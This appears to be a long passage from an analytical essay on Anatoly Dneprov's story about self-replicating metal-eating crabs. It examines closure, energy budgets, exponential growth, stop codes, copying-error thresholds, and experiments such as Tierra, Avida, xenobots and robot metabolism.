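Von Neumann supplied his machine with ready-made parts. He wrote that this threw half the problem out of the window, perhaps the more important half. Engineers call the omitted half "closure". A self-copying system has closure if it can make every part of the next copy, in sufficient quantity, from what its surroundings supply.

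It is easy to design a machine that copies itself if most of the copy is already built. *Theoretical Background* mentions a robot that "reproduces" by pushing a fuse into a second robot that is otherwise complete. At the opposite extreme, Moore's artificial plant would refine its own materials and then make its own wires, gears and relays. Cookling's crab falls between the two, because he feeds it refined metal but it has to make every part itself.

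| Part of the crab | What the island offers | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Claws, legs and body | Iron | Heat to cast or forge it, or a cutting tool harder than the iron |
| Mirror | Zinc or iron | A fine abrasive for polishing |
| Motors and wiring | Copper wire, iron cores | Insulation |
| Dark red crystal | Possibly copper and air | An efficient way to turn light into electricity |
| Batteries | Zinc, copper and salt water | A sealed case, and chemistry that recharges well |
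| Eyes and control circuits | Copper, iron and perhaps silicon | Glass, a vacuum pump or very pure semiconductors |

Insulation is probably the most damaging item in the table. An electric motor needs current to travel all the way round each turn of its coils. If the copper wire is bare, current crosses from turn to turn and the coil acts as a lump of metal. Manufacturers coated their wire with enamel or wrapped it in cotton to prevent this. The island's shrubs contain fibre and carbon that could be used for insulation, but the crabs don't collect them because they eat metal.

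The crystal may be easier to make than it seems. Cuprous oxide is dark red, forms when copper is heated in air, and produces a current when light strikes it. Manufacturers were using it in light meters by the 1930s. A crab could conceivably make some, but such cells turned only about one per cent or less of the light into electricity, and the crab has only a small mirror to direct light onto one.

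An engineer in 1958 could build control circuits from valves, transistors or relays. Valves need glass and a good vacuum. Transistors need extremely pure germanium or silicon. Relays, which are switches worked by electromagnets, need mostly iron and copper, so they best fit what the crab eats, provided it can solve the insulation problem. But relays are heavy. If each weighed ten grams, a crab made entirely of relays would have about 450 of them, leaving no weight for legs, a mouth or a battery.

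Silicon comes from quartz sand, but the beaches of many tropical islands are ground-up coral and shell, which contain hardly any. Moore's list of materials for a seashore machine, which Freitas and Merkle quote, also includes nitrogen and oxygen from the air, and hydrogen, chlorine, sodium, magnesium and sulphur from sea water. Most of the elements a crab lacks are therefore within a few yards of it, but it has no chemical plant to extract them and turn them into rubber, glass or a transistor.

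Engineers' designs for such a plant have been large. Freitas (1981) describes a lunar factory that would grow from a "seed" of 100 tons. In the NASA design, the seed's equipment for making microelectronics alone weighs about seven tonnes, as much as some 1,500 of Dneprov's crabs, and draws perhaps 20 kilowatts.

A battlefield would suit the crab better than Cookling's island does, because tanks and lorries contain insulated wire, rubber, glass and radio valves. A crab that took these out whole, instead of treating everything as scrap metal, would be much closer to having all it needed. But it would then depend on the enemy's factories for these parts, and the crabs would have to stop making copies once they had used up all the radios.

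Some designers give up closure on purpose. A proposal on an internet forum, *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, describes an automatic workshop in a shed that would build a second workshop in about a month. Its owner would first push a 60-kilogram package of steel castings, electronics and other parts through the door. Dividing the work this way is sensible because chips are light and cheap to post, but whoever sends the packages can stop the reproduction.

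### Machines that have copied themselves

People have built working replicators, but from parts far more finished than an ingot. Lionel Penrose, who had complained about the 32,000 parts, made a very simple replicator in the late 1950s with his son Roger, later famous as a physicist. They cut flat blocks with hooks and notches in two shapes, A and B, and stood them loosely in a tray. When someone shook the tray from side to side, the blocks bumped into one another but did not hook together. If the Penroses first put in an A hooked to a B, the tilt of that pair pushed its neighbours into a position where they also hooked together, forming more AB pairs. Starting with a BA pair produced more BA pairs.

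The blocks show that reproduction does not require a computer or millions of parts. But the Penroses had done all the difficult work beforehand when they shaped the wood, and the person shaking the tray provided the energy. A pair passes on only the order of its two blocks.

Homer Jacobson, an American chemist, also demonstrated self-copying, using a model railway, in 1958, the year of Dneprov's story. "Head" and "tail" cars ran round a loop of track. Jacobson placed one head and one tail together on a siding as the first "organism". When suitable cars came past, the organism switched the points to send a head and then a tail onto the next siding, where they formed a second organism that could do the same. The machine selected its parts and controlled the assembly, two jobs that the lathe leaves to the machinist, but Jacobson supplied complete cars, the track and the electricity.

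The roboticist Hod Lipson and colleagues at Cornell University extended the idea to three dimensions in 2005, using ten-centimetre cubes that could swivel across the diagonal and grip one another with electromagnets. Each cube had its own motor and microprocessor. A tower of four cubes bent over, picked up fresh cubes from fixed feeding points and stacked them into a second tower in about two and a half minutes. People had made the cubes, and they refilled the feeding points as the tower emptied them.

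The "xenobots" of Sam Kriegman and colleagues (2021) are made of living cells instead of metal. The researchers let skin cells from frog embryos form clumps of about 3,000 cells, which swim using tiny hairs. In a dish of loose frog cells, the swimming clumps swept the cells into piles, and piles that were big enough grew into new swimming clumps after about five days. Round clumps usually produced one new generation this way, and at most two. The team then used a computer to search for better shapes, and clumps cut into the resulting C shape produced up to four generations.

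The offspring of a C-shaped parent were round, so the improvement was not inherited. A xenobot pushes cells together, and the cells then form a new xenobot using machinery they already have. Von Neumann had warned against choosing parts as capable as whole organisms, since the parts then do everything one set out to explain. Xenobots do reproduce by movement, which biologists had not seen in whole organisms before, but they depend on people to keep adding fresh cells to the dish.

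The work closest to Dneprov's plot came from Lipson's later group at Columbia University. In *Robot Metabolism*, Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2024) built robots that grow by taking in parts from their surroundings and from other robots. To count as having a "metabolism", a robot must grow without physical help from anything except robots made of the same components, and it may receive only energy and material in the form of robots or robot parts.

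Their component is the Truss Link, a bar 28 centimetres long that weighs 280 grams and can stretch to 43 centimetres. A freely turning magnet at each end lets links join at almost any angle. A single link can only crawl forwards and backwards. In the main experiment, six links formed a triangle and a three-pointed star, and the triangle then absorbed the star. The combined shape crawled off a ledge and folded itself against an obstacle into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces. The tetrahedron picked up a seventh link and used it as a walking stick, which made it about two-thirds faster down a slope.

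In another test, the walking tetrahedron attached itself to a replacement link, dropped one that had run out of power, and walked on with the new one. The team also had one robot help build another. A finished tetrahedron stood over a gap and lifted a flat arrangement of six links from above so that they could close up into a second tetrahedron. This took 61 trials to get right, and after the last change to the set-up it worked three times in ten. This is close to reproduction, but the new robot still has to find a walking stick before it matches its helper.

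The robots passed the test of assembling themselves, but in all these physical experiments a person at a keyboard controlled the links and decided what should happen next, as in the home workshop with its lathe. The researchers also simulated what the links would do under random commands, in 2,000 runs of 20 minutes each. The combined triangle and star formed in 44.3 per cent of the runs, helped by convenient starting positions, and the tetrahedron never formed. Wyder and colleagues argue that it would have formed with more runs, because their operator managed it on the sixth attempt after the last adjustment to the course. That is weak evidence about what random commands would produce, since the operator was trying to make a tetrahedron and had had plenty of practice.

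Dneprov's crabs also take material from one another, but they use it differently. A Truss Link robot uses a captured link as it is, while a crab treats its victim as raw metal and has to make every part again. This takes much more work, but it lets the crab build new parts to its own measurements. People make the links in one size, from motors, batteries and electronics bought ready-made at more than $200 a link, and the seven on the carpet could not make an eighth however long they went on taking parts from one another.

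## How fast the crabs would multiply and what would stop them

If a crab really could make all its own parts, including insulation and batteries, repeated copying would soon turn one crab into an army. Cookling works out the numbers for Bud over supper on the first full day of copying. They started with one crab the day before and now have eight, so he expects 64 the next day and 512 the day after. In ten days, he says, there will be more than ten million crabs, which will need thirty thousand tons of metal.

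A population grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period. If the crabs multiply eightfold in a day, they double three times, so each crab has eight hours to build a copy. At that rate, one crab becomes 8ⁿ crabs after n days.

| Day | Crabs | Metal, at 3 kg each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 24 kg |
| 2 | 64 | 192 kg |
| 3 | 512 | 1.5 tonnes |
| 4 | 4,096 | 12.3 tonnes |
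| 8 | 16.8 million | 50,000 tonnes |
| 10 | 1.07 billion | 3.2 million tonnes |
| 14 | 4.4 trillion | 13 billion tonnes |

Bud puts the population at over four thousand after four days, which fits the growth rate, though he is relying on Cookling's calculations rather than a count. The ten-day figure of "more than ten million" is too low. The crabs would pass ten million on day eight and reach about a billion by day ten. The figure is still technically true, but an engineer with a weapon to sell would hardly understate the number that much on purpose, so the mistake is probably Dneprov's.

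Thirty thousand tons divided among ten million crabs is three kilograms each. In the Bulgarian translation of Dneprov's story, the first crab weighs no more than three kilograms, but in the Mir version it weighs ten pounds, or 4.5 kilograms. The lower weight is probably the original because it fits the totals.

Cookling also claims that the crabs would use up all the metal on Earth within a month. The world now has very roughly 30 billion tonnes of steel in use, enough for ten trillion crabs, and at his rate they would finish it in a little over 14 days. The size of the stock makes little difference, since with only an eighth as much steel they would finish just one day sooner. By day 30, crabs multiplying at that rate would have about 600 times the mass of the Earth, so something must stop the growth long before then.

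He hopes to make the finished weapon copy itself two or three times faster and strip an enemy of metal in two or three days. At double speed, one crab would become about 262,000 in three days, and together they would consume less than 800 tonnes of metal, the weight of about 22 medium tanks. At triple speed, it would become 134 million, and they would consume 400,000 tonnes. His plan would therefore work only at triple speed, unless the army released a large number of crabs at the start.

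### Metal and distance

For 4,096 crabs, each of the seven crates would have to hold 1.75 tonnes of ingots. That much solid iron fits in a cube about 60 centimetres on a side, so the crates need not be large. But two men with a luggage barrow would have to move four tonnes a day for three days. At 150 kilograms a load, with the heaps a kilometre away on average, they would walk more than 50 kilometres a day over sand in equatorial heat. They probably brought less metal and got fewer crabs, though twice as much metal would have lasted only eight hours longer.

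The first fight comes on day five, about when the metal should be running out, with some twenty crabs crowded round a pit of buried zinc. Each crab needs all three metals, so it can be short of zinc while surrounded by iron. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) describes the same bottleneck for hypothetical microscopic replicators. Sulphur is so scarce relative to what existing designs need that waiting for it could make copying up to 41 times slower.

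Ecologists often describe growth towards a limit with the logistic equation, which Freitas and Merkle apply to machines:

dN/dt = RN(1 − N/K)

N is the number of replicators, R is their fastest growth rate, and K is the number their surroundings can support. On the island, K is the total weight of metal divided by the weight of one crab. In the equation, growth slows gradually as N approaches K. The crabs' growth would probably stop more abruptly, because a crab beside an ingot can work at full speed until the ingot is gone.

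After that, the crabs must take apart at least one old crab to build each new one. Freitas and Merkle also discuss predator-prey equations, in which the two populations can rise and fall in cycles, like lynx and hares in Canada. But hares have grass to eat, while nothing replenishes the crabs' metal once the ingots are gone, and they lose a little in sparks whenever they cut each other up. If the crabs also get bigger, there must be fewer of them. Twelve tonnes of metal would make only about forty crabs if each were a hundred times as heavy as the first.

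On a continent, distance would also limit the swarm's growth. To reach the far side of the world in 14 days, a crab would have to average nearly 60 kilometres an hour without stopping, even across oceans. Crabs in the middle of the swarm would soon run out of fresh metal, so only those at the edge could keep multiplying. The area a swarm has reached grows roughly with the square of time, so it would increase by 21 per cent between day ten and day eleven, while under Cookling's rule the number of crabs would increase eightfold.

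An army could avoid much of this by dropping crabs from aircraft. Freitas estimates that replicators drifting at ten metres a second would need about 30 days to cover the Earth from one release point, but only three days from a hundred evenly spaced ones.

### Sunlight on a small mirror

Energy limits the crabs much more than distance does. Cookling explains that the mirror feeds a silicon cell, which runs the crab by day and charges its battery for the night. Dneprov does not give the mirror's size, but ten centimetres across seems reasonable for a crab that looks like a toy.

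Such a mirror has an area of 0.0079 square metres. If it follows the sun all day under a clear equatorial sky, it might receive 8 kilowatt-hours per square metre, or 0.063 kilowatt-hours in all. A cell that converts 15 per cent of this into electricity, which is generous for 1958, yields just under 0.01 kilowatt-hours a day, less than a full charge for a modern phone.

Heating and melting three kilograms of iron takes about 1 kilowatt-hour. The crab would therefore need over a hundred days of sunshine to build one copy, instead of eight hours. When the *Dove* came back after twenty days, the first crab would have finished less than a fifth of its first copy.

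Bud sees the crab slice pieces off the ingots with an electric arc, which melts only the metal along the cut, so the crab need not melt all the metal it uses. If it melts a tenth of the iron, a copy takes about ten days, and the *Dove* would find perhaps four crabs when it returns. This estimate leaves out the silicon, which Cookling says the crabs extract from sand with the same arc. Extracting ten grams would take at least another nine days' energy.

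A three-kilogram crab would need a mirror about 1.8 metres across to melt all the iron and still keep to eight hours. Shortly after day seven, there would be enough mirrors to cover the island. Once the crabs shaded one another, extra crabs would not increase the total light collected, so they would add a constant number of copies each day instead of a growing one. Freitas calls the equivalent effect in a cloud of solar-powered dust the "opacity brake".

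Zinc would be a better source of energy than the sun. A kilogram can release up to about 1.3 kilowatt-hours as it reacts with oxygen in a battery, and the battery could use salt water. Dneprov's crabs drink from the sea, and Cookling says this is how they charge. A crab that ran on zinc could come much closer to the story's timetable, but it would consume nearly a kilogram of the metal as fuel for every copy it made, and could recover that metal only by putting the energy back in.

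### Artificial plants and grey goo

Edward Moore gave his "artificial living plants" a more believable timetable. In the 1956 article that Freitas and Merkle quote, he supposed that a plant would copy itself once a year, giving more than a billion after 30 years. The crabs reach the same number on Cookling's tenth day, also after thirty doublings.

Moore wanted the growth for economic reasons: an automatic factory is simpler to design, but it produces goods at a constant rate, while the plants' output would keep doubling. He also saw that the plants would soon fill the oceans and continents if nobody held them back, so he suggested making them migrate, like lemmings, to places where people could harvest them. If the plants double every year, harvesting half of them each year keeps their number steady. To do the same with the crabs, someone would have to collect seven out of every eight each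 day.

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer K. Eric Drexler imagined much smaller replicators. He warned that bacteria-sized machines that could eat almost anything might "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days", a threat people called "grey goo". These machines would avoid the crab's worst difficulty because their food would also be their fuel. Freitas estimates that the living matter on a square metre of land holds about ten times as much energy as sunlight delivers there in an eight-hour day.

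He first calculates that if copying time were the only limit and each replicator needed 100 seconds to make another, a single one could convert the biosphere in about two hours. He then accounts for waste heat. Building a kilogram of replicators would probably release about 100 million joules, and the Earth can radiate heat away only so fast. Goo that warmed the planet by no more than about 4°C would take some 20 months to do the same. Faster goo would warm the planet more, and people would notice it sooner.

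The result depends heavily on how efficient the machines are. By Freitas's figures, replicators that wasted a thousandth as much energy could complete their last doubling in about 1,000 seconds without boiling the water around them, though he knew of no design that could do this. Peter McCluskey (2000), in *Re: poly: New paper on Grey Goo problem*, questioned whether all the heat would necessarily slow the spread.

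Freitas concludes that watchful defenders would have time to respond, but the defences he describes include tiny robots that visit every plant and animal cell on Earth about once a year. Hal Finney, a programmer, objected that the goo could destroy the world many times over before anyone built such a system. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2000) agreed in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*. The objection is a good one, because Freitas gives the defenders far better technology than the attackers, and the extra time the heat gives defenders helps only if they already have something to deploy.

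Drexler later argued that nobody would have a good reason to build grey goo. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) summarises a paper he wrote with Chris Phoenix, *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, which argues that manufacturers could make the same products more simply and efficiently with machines that do not replicate themselves. He pictures a desktop factory with a fan and rubber feet, no more mobile than a printer. He still thinks runaway replicators are physically possible, but calls grey goo "an obsolete distraction" from what people might do deliberately with the technology.

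This argument is strong for manufacturers but weak for Cookling, who wants a machine that feeds itself and spreads. Drexler remarks that the scenario would have attracted less attention under the name "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication", a description that fits the crabs. Freitas also thinks such machines are very unlikely to arise purely by accident, but makes an exception for deliberate experiments in artificial life.

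### A code to stop them

When Bud asks what will happen once the crabs have eaten the enemy's metal and crawl home, Cookling says the designers could build in a secret code that his own side could use to stop them at the border. The crabs would also deliver the enemy's metal, much as Moore's plants would migrate to be harvested. Cookling describes the code as a possible feature and seems not to have put it in the prototype.

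A stop signal has to reach almost every crab. If it stops 99.9 per cent of a billion crabs, the remaining million will grow back to a billion in three and a third days at Cookling's rate. If the signal is repeated daily and stops nine-tenths of the working crabs each time, the remaining tenth grows eightfold before the next signal, so the population shrinks by a fifth each day and a billion crabs die out in about three months. But this works only if different crabs miss the signal each time. A crab in a railway tunnel may miss it every day, and so may a crab with a broken receiver, which copying errors could conceivably cause.

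Any crabs still working would also use the stopped ones for metal. When Bud kicks a crab onto its back, two others start cutting it up almost at once. A successful stop signal would leave tonnes of refined metal for any crab the signal didn't reach.

The code would also be hard to keep secret, because the weapon works by filling enemy territory with copies of itself. Every copy would contain the equipment that recognises the code, and enemy engineers could take a few apart to find it. They could also record the signal at the border and play it back at home. Modern cryptography partly solves this by letting a machine check that a command is genuine without containing the secret needed to issue one, but nobody had published that idea in 1958.

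If the code failed, people would have to destroy the crabs. To find how many defenders this takes, Freitas multiplies the number of replicators by the time needed to destroy one, then divides by the time a replicator takes to copy itself. If a person can smash a crab in a minute, nine people working round the clock could hold the day-four population steady. On day ten it would take more than two million people, and they would have to carry off the wreckage before other crabs could use it.

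Crabs that stopped by default would be safer. Freitas and Merkle describe replicators that make a fixed number of copies for a fixed number of generations and then turn to other work. If each crab built three copies and the line ended after eight generations, there would be 9,841 crabs. They would stop without anyone sending a signal, so there would be no signal to steal. But each parent would have to pass the correct count to its offspring, which would be difficult for crabs that copy one another by eye.

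Cookling could instead supply one essential part himself, like the owner of the self-copying workshop in a shed. But his army would then have to deliver a part behind enemy lines for every new crab, and the crabs could multiply no faster than the parts arrived.

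## Whether copying errors would produce better crabs

Cookling needs his crabs to improve as well as multiply. Suppose they somehow find the energy to keep to his timetable of three generations a day. The later crabs still have to be better than the first one. His case for expecting this comes down to five steps:

1. No crab builds an exact copy of itself.
2. Each crab copies its own body, errors included, instead of going back to the original crab.
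3. A few of the errors help a crab to get metal and build more copies.
4. Crabs with harmful errors lose fights, and the winners turn their metal into more crabs.
5. The crabs therefore improve without anyone drawing a blueprint.

He is right that no physical machine makes perfect copies. But he doesn't say how many errors a crab can tolerate or how long a helpful error takes to spread, and he treats wear and damage as unimportant.

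### What a worn crab passes on

A crab copies its body in its current condition, so the copy inherits any wear. If a claw has worn down by a millimetre, the copy starts with a claw that is a millimetre short and wears it down further. If crabs were built from a stored description instead, each new claw would be the original length.

The difference grows with every generation. If a claw loses 1 per cent of its length before each copying, the claws of the fiftieth generation are about 40 per cent shorter than the first crab's. With a stored description, they would be 1 per cent shorter. Random errors in either direction build up more slowly because some cancel out. A random error of 1 per cent in each copy typically adds up to about 7 per cent after 50 generations.

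Writing about Etzler's moulds, Taylor similarly argues that information held in the shape of a mould, or in the machine's own design, gives much less scope for inherited variation than von Neumann's digital description. In von Neumann's chain of girders, a slightly bent girder still stands for 1, and the copier reproduces it as a straight one. The copy therefore loses small faults but keeps a change from 1 to 0. Copying does not correct a crab's claws in this way, so if a crab happens to get claws of an ideal length, its descendants will drift away from that length unless selection keeps bringing them back to it.

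An island like this could test Darwin's theory even though the crabs inherit acquired changes. Natural selection requires offspring to vary and to resemble their parents, but it does not require any particular mechanism of inheritance. Darwin himself thought that animals could pass on some changes acquired during life, and in 1868 he proposed particles that carried them from the organs to the germ cells. He might have accepted the crabs' heredity, but in 1958 most geneticists outside Lysenko's camp would have rejected it. In the 1880s the German biologist August Weismann cut the tails off several generations of mice, and their young still grew full tails, whereas if Cookling broke a leg off a crab, its descendants would have five legs.

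So the island could show natural selection at work, but it would be a poor model of evolution in animals. The experiment also lacks a control. If all the crabs got smaller, Cookling could not tell whether small crabs were outcompeting large ones or every line was shrinking from wear. He would need a second island with plenty of metal and no fighting. If the crabs shrank there too, wear would be the more likely cause.

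Nearly everything that happens to a crab during its life makes it worse. The fights over cobalt, which Cookling was relying on to improve the copies, would therefore lower their quality.

### How many errors a good design can survive

In 1971 the German chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how accurate copying must be for selection to preserve a good design. Suppose the best type of crab builds *s* copies for every one that an ordinary crab builds, but only a fraction *Q* of them are exact. The rest are ordinary crabs. The best type can hold its place only if *s* × *Q* is greater than 1. If a crab has *L* parts and copies each one correctly with probability *q*, then *Q* is *q* multiplied by itself *L* times, and the condition becomes:

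qᴸ > 1/s

*Quantitative Nonequilibrium Pathway from Fundamental Physics to the Emergence and Persistence of Exoplanetary Biospheres* (2026) gives the rule in this form and in a more convenient one, in which the average number of errors per copy must be less than the natural logarithm of *s*. Biologists call this limit the error threshold.

A crab with 1,000 parts and an error rate of one in a thousand per part makes one error per copy on average. The proportion of exact copies is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent. The best type then has to build 1/0.37, or about 2.7, times as many copies as the others.

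| Parts in the crab | Exact copies, at one error per 1,000 parts | Highest error rate at which a type with a twofold advantage survives |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 1 in 144 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 1 in 1,440 |
| 10,000 | 0.0045% | 1 in 14,400 |
| 32,000 | 1 in 80 trillion | 1 in 46,000 |

The last row uses Kemeny's minimum for a self-replicating machine.

A type that only just clears the threshold is still rare. By a formula that Solé and De Domenico (2025) derive in *Bifurcations and Phase Transitions in the Origins of Life*, a 1,000-part crab with a threefold advantage would settle at about 5 per cent of the population, and one with a fivefold advantage at 21 per cent. With a twofold advantage it would disappear, and even if every crab on the island began as the best type, fewer than one in twenty would belong to it after six generations, or two days. According to *The relationship between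 the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest, and natural selection*, the population in Eigen's model then drifts among the possible designs instead of gathering around one.

Eigen's simplest case is too strict for most real replicators because it treats every error as equally harmful, when some, such as a scratch on a crab's leg, have no effect. In *Local Neutral Networks Help Maintain Inaccurately Replicating Ribozymes*, Szilágyi, Kun and Szathmáry (2014) discuss RNA molecules that can change at some positions and still keep the shape they need to work. Allowing for such harmless changes raised the tolerable error rate from 3.3 to 5.3 per cent per position in one molecule, and from 4.2 to 14.4 per cent in another. If half the errors in a 1,000-part crab were harmless, the best type would need an advantage of about 1.6 instead of 2.7, and if nine-tenths were harmless, it would need only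 about 1.1.

This assumes that errors which are harmless separately are also harmless together. Szilágyi and colleagues caution that they may not be, and in machinery they often aren't. A slightly thick pin fits a normal hole, and a normal pin fits a slightly narrow hole, but the thick pin jams in the narrow hole.

High error rates can also change which design wins. Suppose a fast crab builds four copies and 30 per cent of them work, while a slower one builds two and 80 per cent work. On average, the slower crab leaves 1.6 working copies and the fast one only 1.2. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest", because the winning design sits on a broad plateau of designs that are nearly as good, rather than on a narrow peak. Cookling might therefore get crabs that tolerate copying errors but are no better in other ways.

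### Fifty generations

Once the men have set out the metal, about 17 of the twenty days are left, enough for some 50 generations. The population reaches roughly 4,000 on day four, after 12 generations. If it stays at that size, the island produces about 160,000 crabs over the remaining 39 generations. At one error per copy, selection has about 160,000 errors to act on, and if one in 10,000 is useful, about 16 of them are useful.

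Each useful error starts in a single crab. An error that doubles the number of copies takes 12 generations, or four days, to spread to half of a population of 4,000. One that adds 10 per cent takes 87 generations, and the *Dove* would be back long before then. To reach half the population in 39 generations, an error has to add about 24 per cent and appear almost at once. Many useful errors would die out by chance before they spread. The British biologist J. B. S. Haldane showed in 1927 that a new variant with a small advantage survives with a probability of about twice that advantage, so nine out of ten errors that add 5 per cent would die out.

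Errors in the first few copies are an exception, because they can become common without giving any advantage. If every line grows equally fast, half of all later crabs descend from the first copy and inherit its errors. By day four, a few early errors could make the crabs look quite different from Cookling's prototype.

Recycling the losers keeps the experiment going. Without it, copying would stop when the ingots ran out, around day five, and selection would have little time to act. But the metal goes to the nearest crab, which need not have a better design. The crab that Bud kicks over dies because of the kick, whatever its design. The metal would also get worse with each round of eating, because a crab that slices up its neighbour with an electric arc is likely to mix iron, copper and zinc. Steelmakers who use scrap have to limit how much copper wire gets into it, because even a few tenths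 of a per cent of copper can make hot steel crack.

### Tierra: programs that copied their own bodies

The closest thing to Cookling's island that anyone has run is a computer program called Tierra. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes how Ray, a biologist at the University of Delaware, filled a block of computer memory with small programs that copied themselves. The ancestor had 80 instructions. It found its own length by locating the markers at its two ends and subtracting their positions, then reserved a free block of that size and copied itself there one instruction at a time. The memory had room for 60,000 instructions. When it held about 375 programs, a routine called the "reaper" began deleting the oldest. Programs that often malfunctioned moved up the queue for deletion.

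Tierra changed one binary digit at random for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions that the programs copied. By Eigen's arithmetic, at least 92 per cent of the ancestor's copies were exact. Tierra also changed random digits anywhere in memory, including inside living programs, which then copied the damage into their offspring. Like a crab, a Tierran program has only its body to copy. But damage turns an instruction into another of the 32 possible instructions, rather than wearing it down by 1 per cent. Inheriting damage does not prevent evolution if the body consists of distinct units like these.

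One wrong digit in the middle of the ancestor produced a false end marker, so the program measured its length as 45 instructions and copied only those. The short offspring had no copying routine, but it could act as a parasite by running the one in a neighbouring program. Programs of 79 instructions that resisted these parasites then appeared, followed by parasites of 51 instructions that overcame the resistance. There were also "hyper-parasites", which took over a parasite's processor and made it copy them instead.

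Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions executed. The ancestor needed a little over 800 instructions to copy itself, so one generation of 375 programs took about 300,000. The first parasites therefore probably appeared after about ten generations. Fifty generations of crabs would be enough for a change of that kind. *Messenger*, a University of Delaware publication, reports that the smallest program to evolve had only 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times faster than the ancestor.

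These quick gains came from leaving things out, much as Dneprov's small crabs become light by losing their batteries. Larger programs took much longer to appear. In the long runs where size brought no automatic advantage, programs stayed at around 80 instructions for very roughly 600 to 4,700 generations (178 million to 1.44 billion executed instructions) before jumping to 400 or more.

Growth could also be fatal. Two of Ray's communities died shortly after their programs grew from around 400 instructions to between 700 and 1,400, with the error rate unchanged. At that rate, each copy of a 1,400-instruction program would have had about 0.5 to 1.5 errors on average. Ray suspected that the programs had "melted", which fits Eigen's threshold well. A giant crab would run the same risk if it had more parts than its ancestors, but not if its parts were only bigger.

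### Why most changes break a machine

Ray did not expect ordinary computer code to evolve. He called it "brittle" because nearly every random change to a working program breaks it. A normal jump instruction contains the exact address of the next piece of code, so one wrong digit sends the computer to a meaningless location. In Tierra, a jump searches for the nearest pattern that matches its own, so it still works if the code has moved. Ray also left numbers out of Tierra's instructions, which kept the total at 32. He calculated that Redcode, the language of a game in which programs compete for memory, has about 100 billion instructions when those containing different numbers are counted separately.

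A crab with rigid rods cut to exact lengths would be brittle in the same way, since a longer leg would no longer meet its rod. Cables with some slack would let the leg grow. Spare parts also help, so a crab with six claws can probably survive a change to one of them, but it has only one mouth. It also helps to keep other functions separate from reproduction, as von Neumann did with the by-product D, but the crabs have no such separate part. A random change to the description of his constructor, copier or controller usually leaves the offspring sterile, while a machine with a changed D still reproduces and passes the change on.

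The size of the change also matters. In 1930, the British statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher compared an organism to a microscope. If the microscope is slightly out of focus, a tiny turn in a random direction has nearly an even chance of improving the picture, while a large random turn will almost certainly make it worse. A slightly longer leg could therefore plausibly improve a crab, but a rewired control circuit is unlikely to.

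Dneprov's crabs change mostly in ways a machine could survive. They get larger or smaller, their legs get longer, and some lose a battery. Even growth has a drawback, since a crab doubled in every dimension weighs eight times as much but has legs only four times as strong. None of these changes gives a crab an ability its ancestors lacked.

### Avida and the evolution of something new

*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) tested whether random errors and selection could produce a complicated new function. The researchers used Avida, another system of self-copying programs. The ancestor had 50 instructions and could only copy itself. Programs received extra processing time for performing any of nine logical operations on numbers. The largest reward was for the hardest operation, "equals", which compares two numbers digit by digit and marks where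 they agree.

The researchers ran 50 separate populations of 3,600 programs each, close to the number of crabs on the island, for nearly 16,000 generations on average. In 23 of them, programs evolved that could perform "equals". The researchers then ran another 50 populations in which only "equals" earned a reward, and it did not evolve in any of them. The programs that succeeded had first evolved simpler operations that were already useful, then reused parts of that code to perform "equals". Some of the changes that led to it were harmful when they first appeared.

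Lenski and colleagues therefore support Cookling on one important point, that copying errors can build something complicated that nobody designed. But they chose a graded set of rewards in advance, while on the island half of a useful new organ brings no reward unless it already helps a crab get metal. The crabs also have little time, since 16,000 generations at three a day would take more than 14 years.

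### Breeding real robots

Luzius Brodbeck, Simon Hauser and Fumiya Iida bred physical robots in experiments they published in 2015. A robot arm they called the "mother" glued together small crawling robots from one to five cubes, some with motors. A camera measured how far each robot travelled. A computer kept the best designs, altered or recombined others, and sent the next set to the arm. The arm built 500 robots over five experiments, in generations of ten, and took about ten minutes to build each robot. The fastest robots of the last generation moved on average more than twice as fast as the fastest of the first.

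That is a large improvement in ten generations, and it suggests that 50 might be plenty. But the first robots were random arrangements of cubes, which are easy to improve on, while Cookling starts with a crab that already walks, cuts metal and copies itself. None of the robots had to build anything. The arm built them from digital descriptions, which stayed intact even if a robot fell apart, so it never copied a worn robot.

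More recent work has made robots' bodies easier to vary. In 2025 Sam Kriegman's group, some of whose members had worked on the xenobots, built walking machines from identical jointed legs, each a complete robot that could move by itself. The researchers compressed the huge number of possible arrangements into a short "design genome" that a computer could search, and built some of the bodies it found. The machines could keep moving after losing limbs. A change in the arrangement usually produces another machine that moves, which is close to what Ray achieved in software. People still made the legs and joined them together. A crab that could swap whole legs with its neighbours would be a much better candidate for evolution than one that melts them down.

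### Whether errors could remove the stop code

Copying errors could also break the receiver for Cookling's stop code. A crab doesn't need the receiver to find metal or build copies, so until somebody sends the code, a crab with a broken receiver does as well as the others, and perhaps slightly better if it has fewer parts to make.

Suppose the receiver has 20 parts, a fault in any one disables it, and the error rate is again one in a thousand. About 2 per cent of copies would lose the receiver in each generation, and their descendants would never regain it. By day four, 21 per cent of the crabs would be unable to receive the signal. By day ten, if the metal lasted, there would be about a billion crabs, and the signal would fail to stop about 45 per cent of them.

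Giving each crab a second receiver would still leave more than 900,000 crabs deaf on day ten, assuming that each receiver has only one part that can fail and that any working receiver can stop the crab. It would take six receivers per crab to bring the expected number below one, and a crab that lost some of the six would save metal. Cookling could instead make the crabs copy themselves only while they receive a signal, so that a crab with a broken receiver could not reproduce. The dangerous error would then be a switch stuck on. Electrical contacts occasionally weld shut, and these crabs work with electric arcs.

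Ray took the general danger seriously, so he ran Tierra on a simulated computer, and its programs could not run outside the simulation. If they had evolved in a real machine's own code, they might have become viruses that were hard to eradicate because they kept changing.

A stored description would make the stop code much safer. The designer could repeat the section for the receiver several times and have each crab correct any copy that differed from the majority, while leaving the section for the legs free to vary. Building errors would still leave perhaps 2 per cent of receivers faulty, but nearly all the offspring of those crabs would have working ones. A signal repeated every day would then wipe out a billion crabs in about twelve days, even if the survivors multiplied eightfold between signals. Cookling's crabs copy their faulty receivers along with everything else, so the descendants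 of crabs that failed to respond to the first signal would also fail to respond to later ones.

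## What the contest favoured and what the engineer wanted

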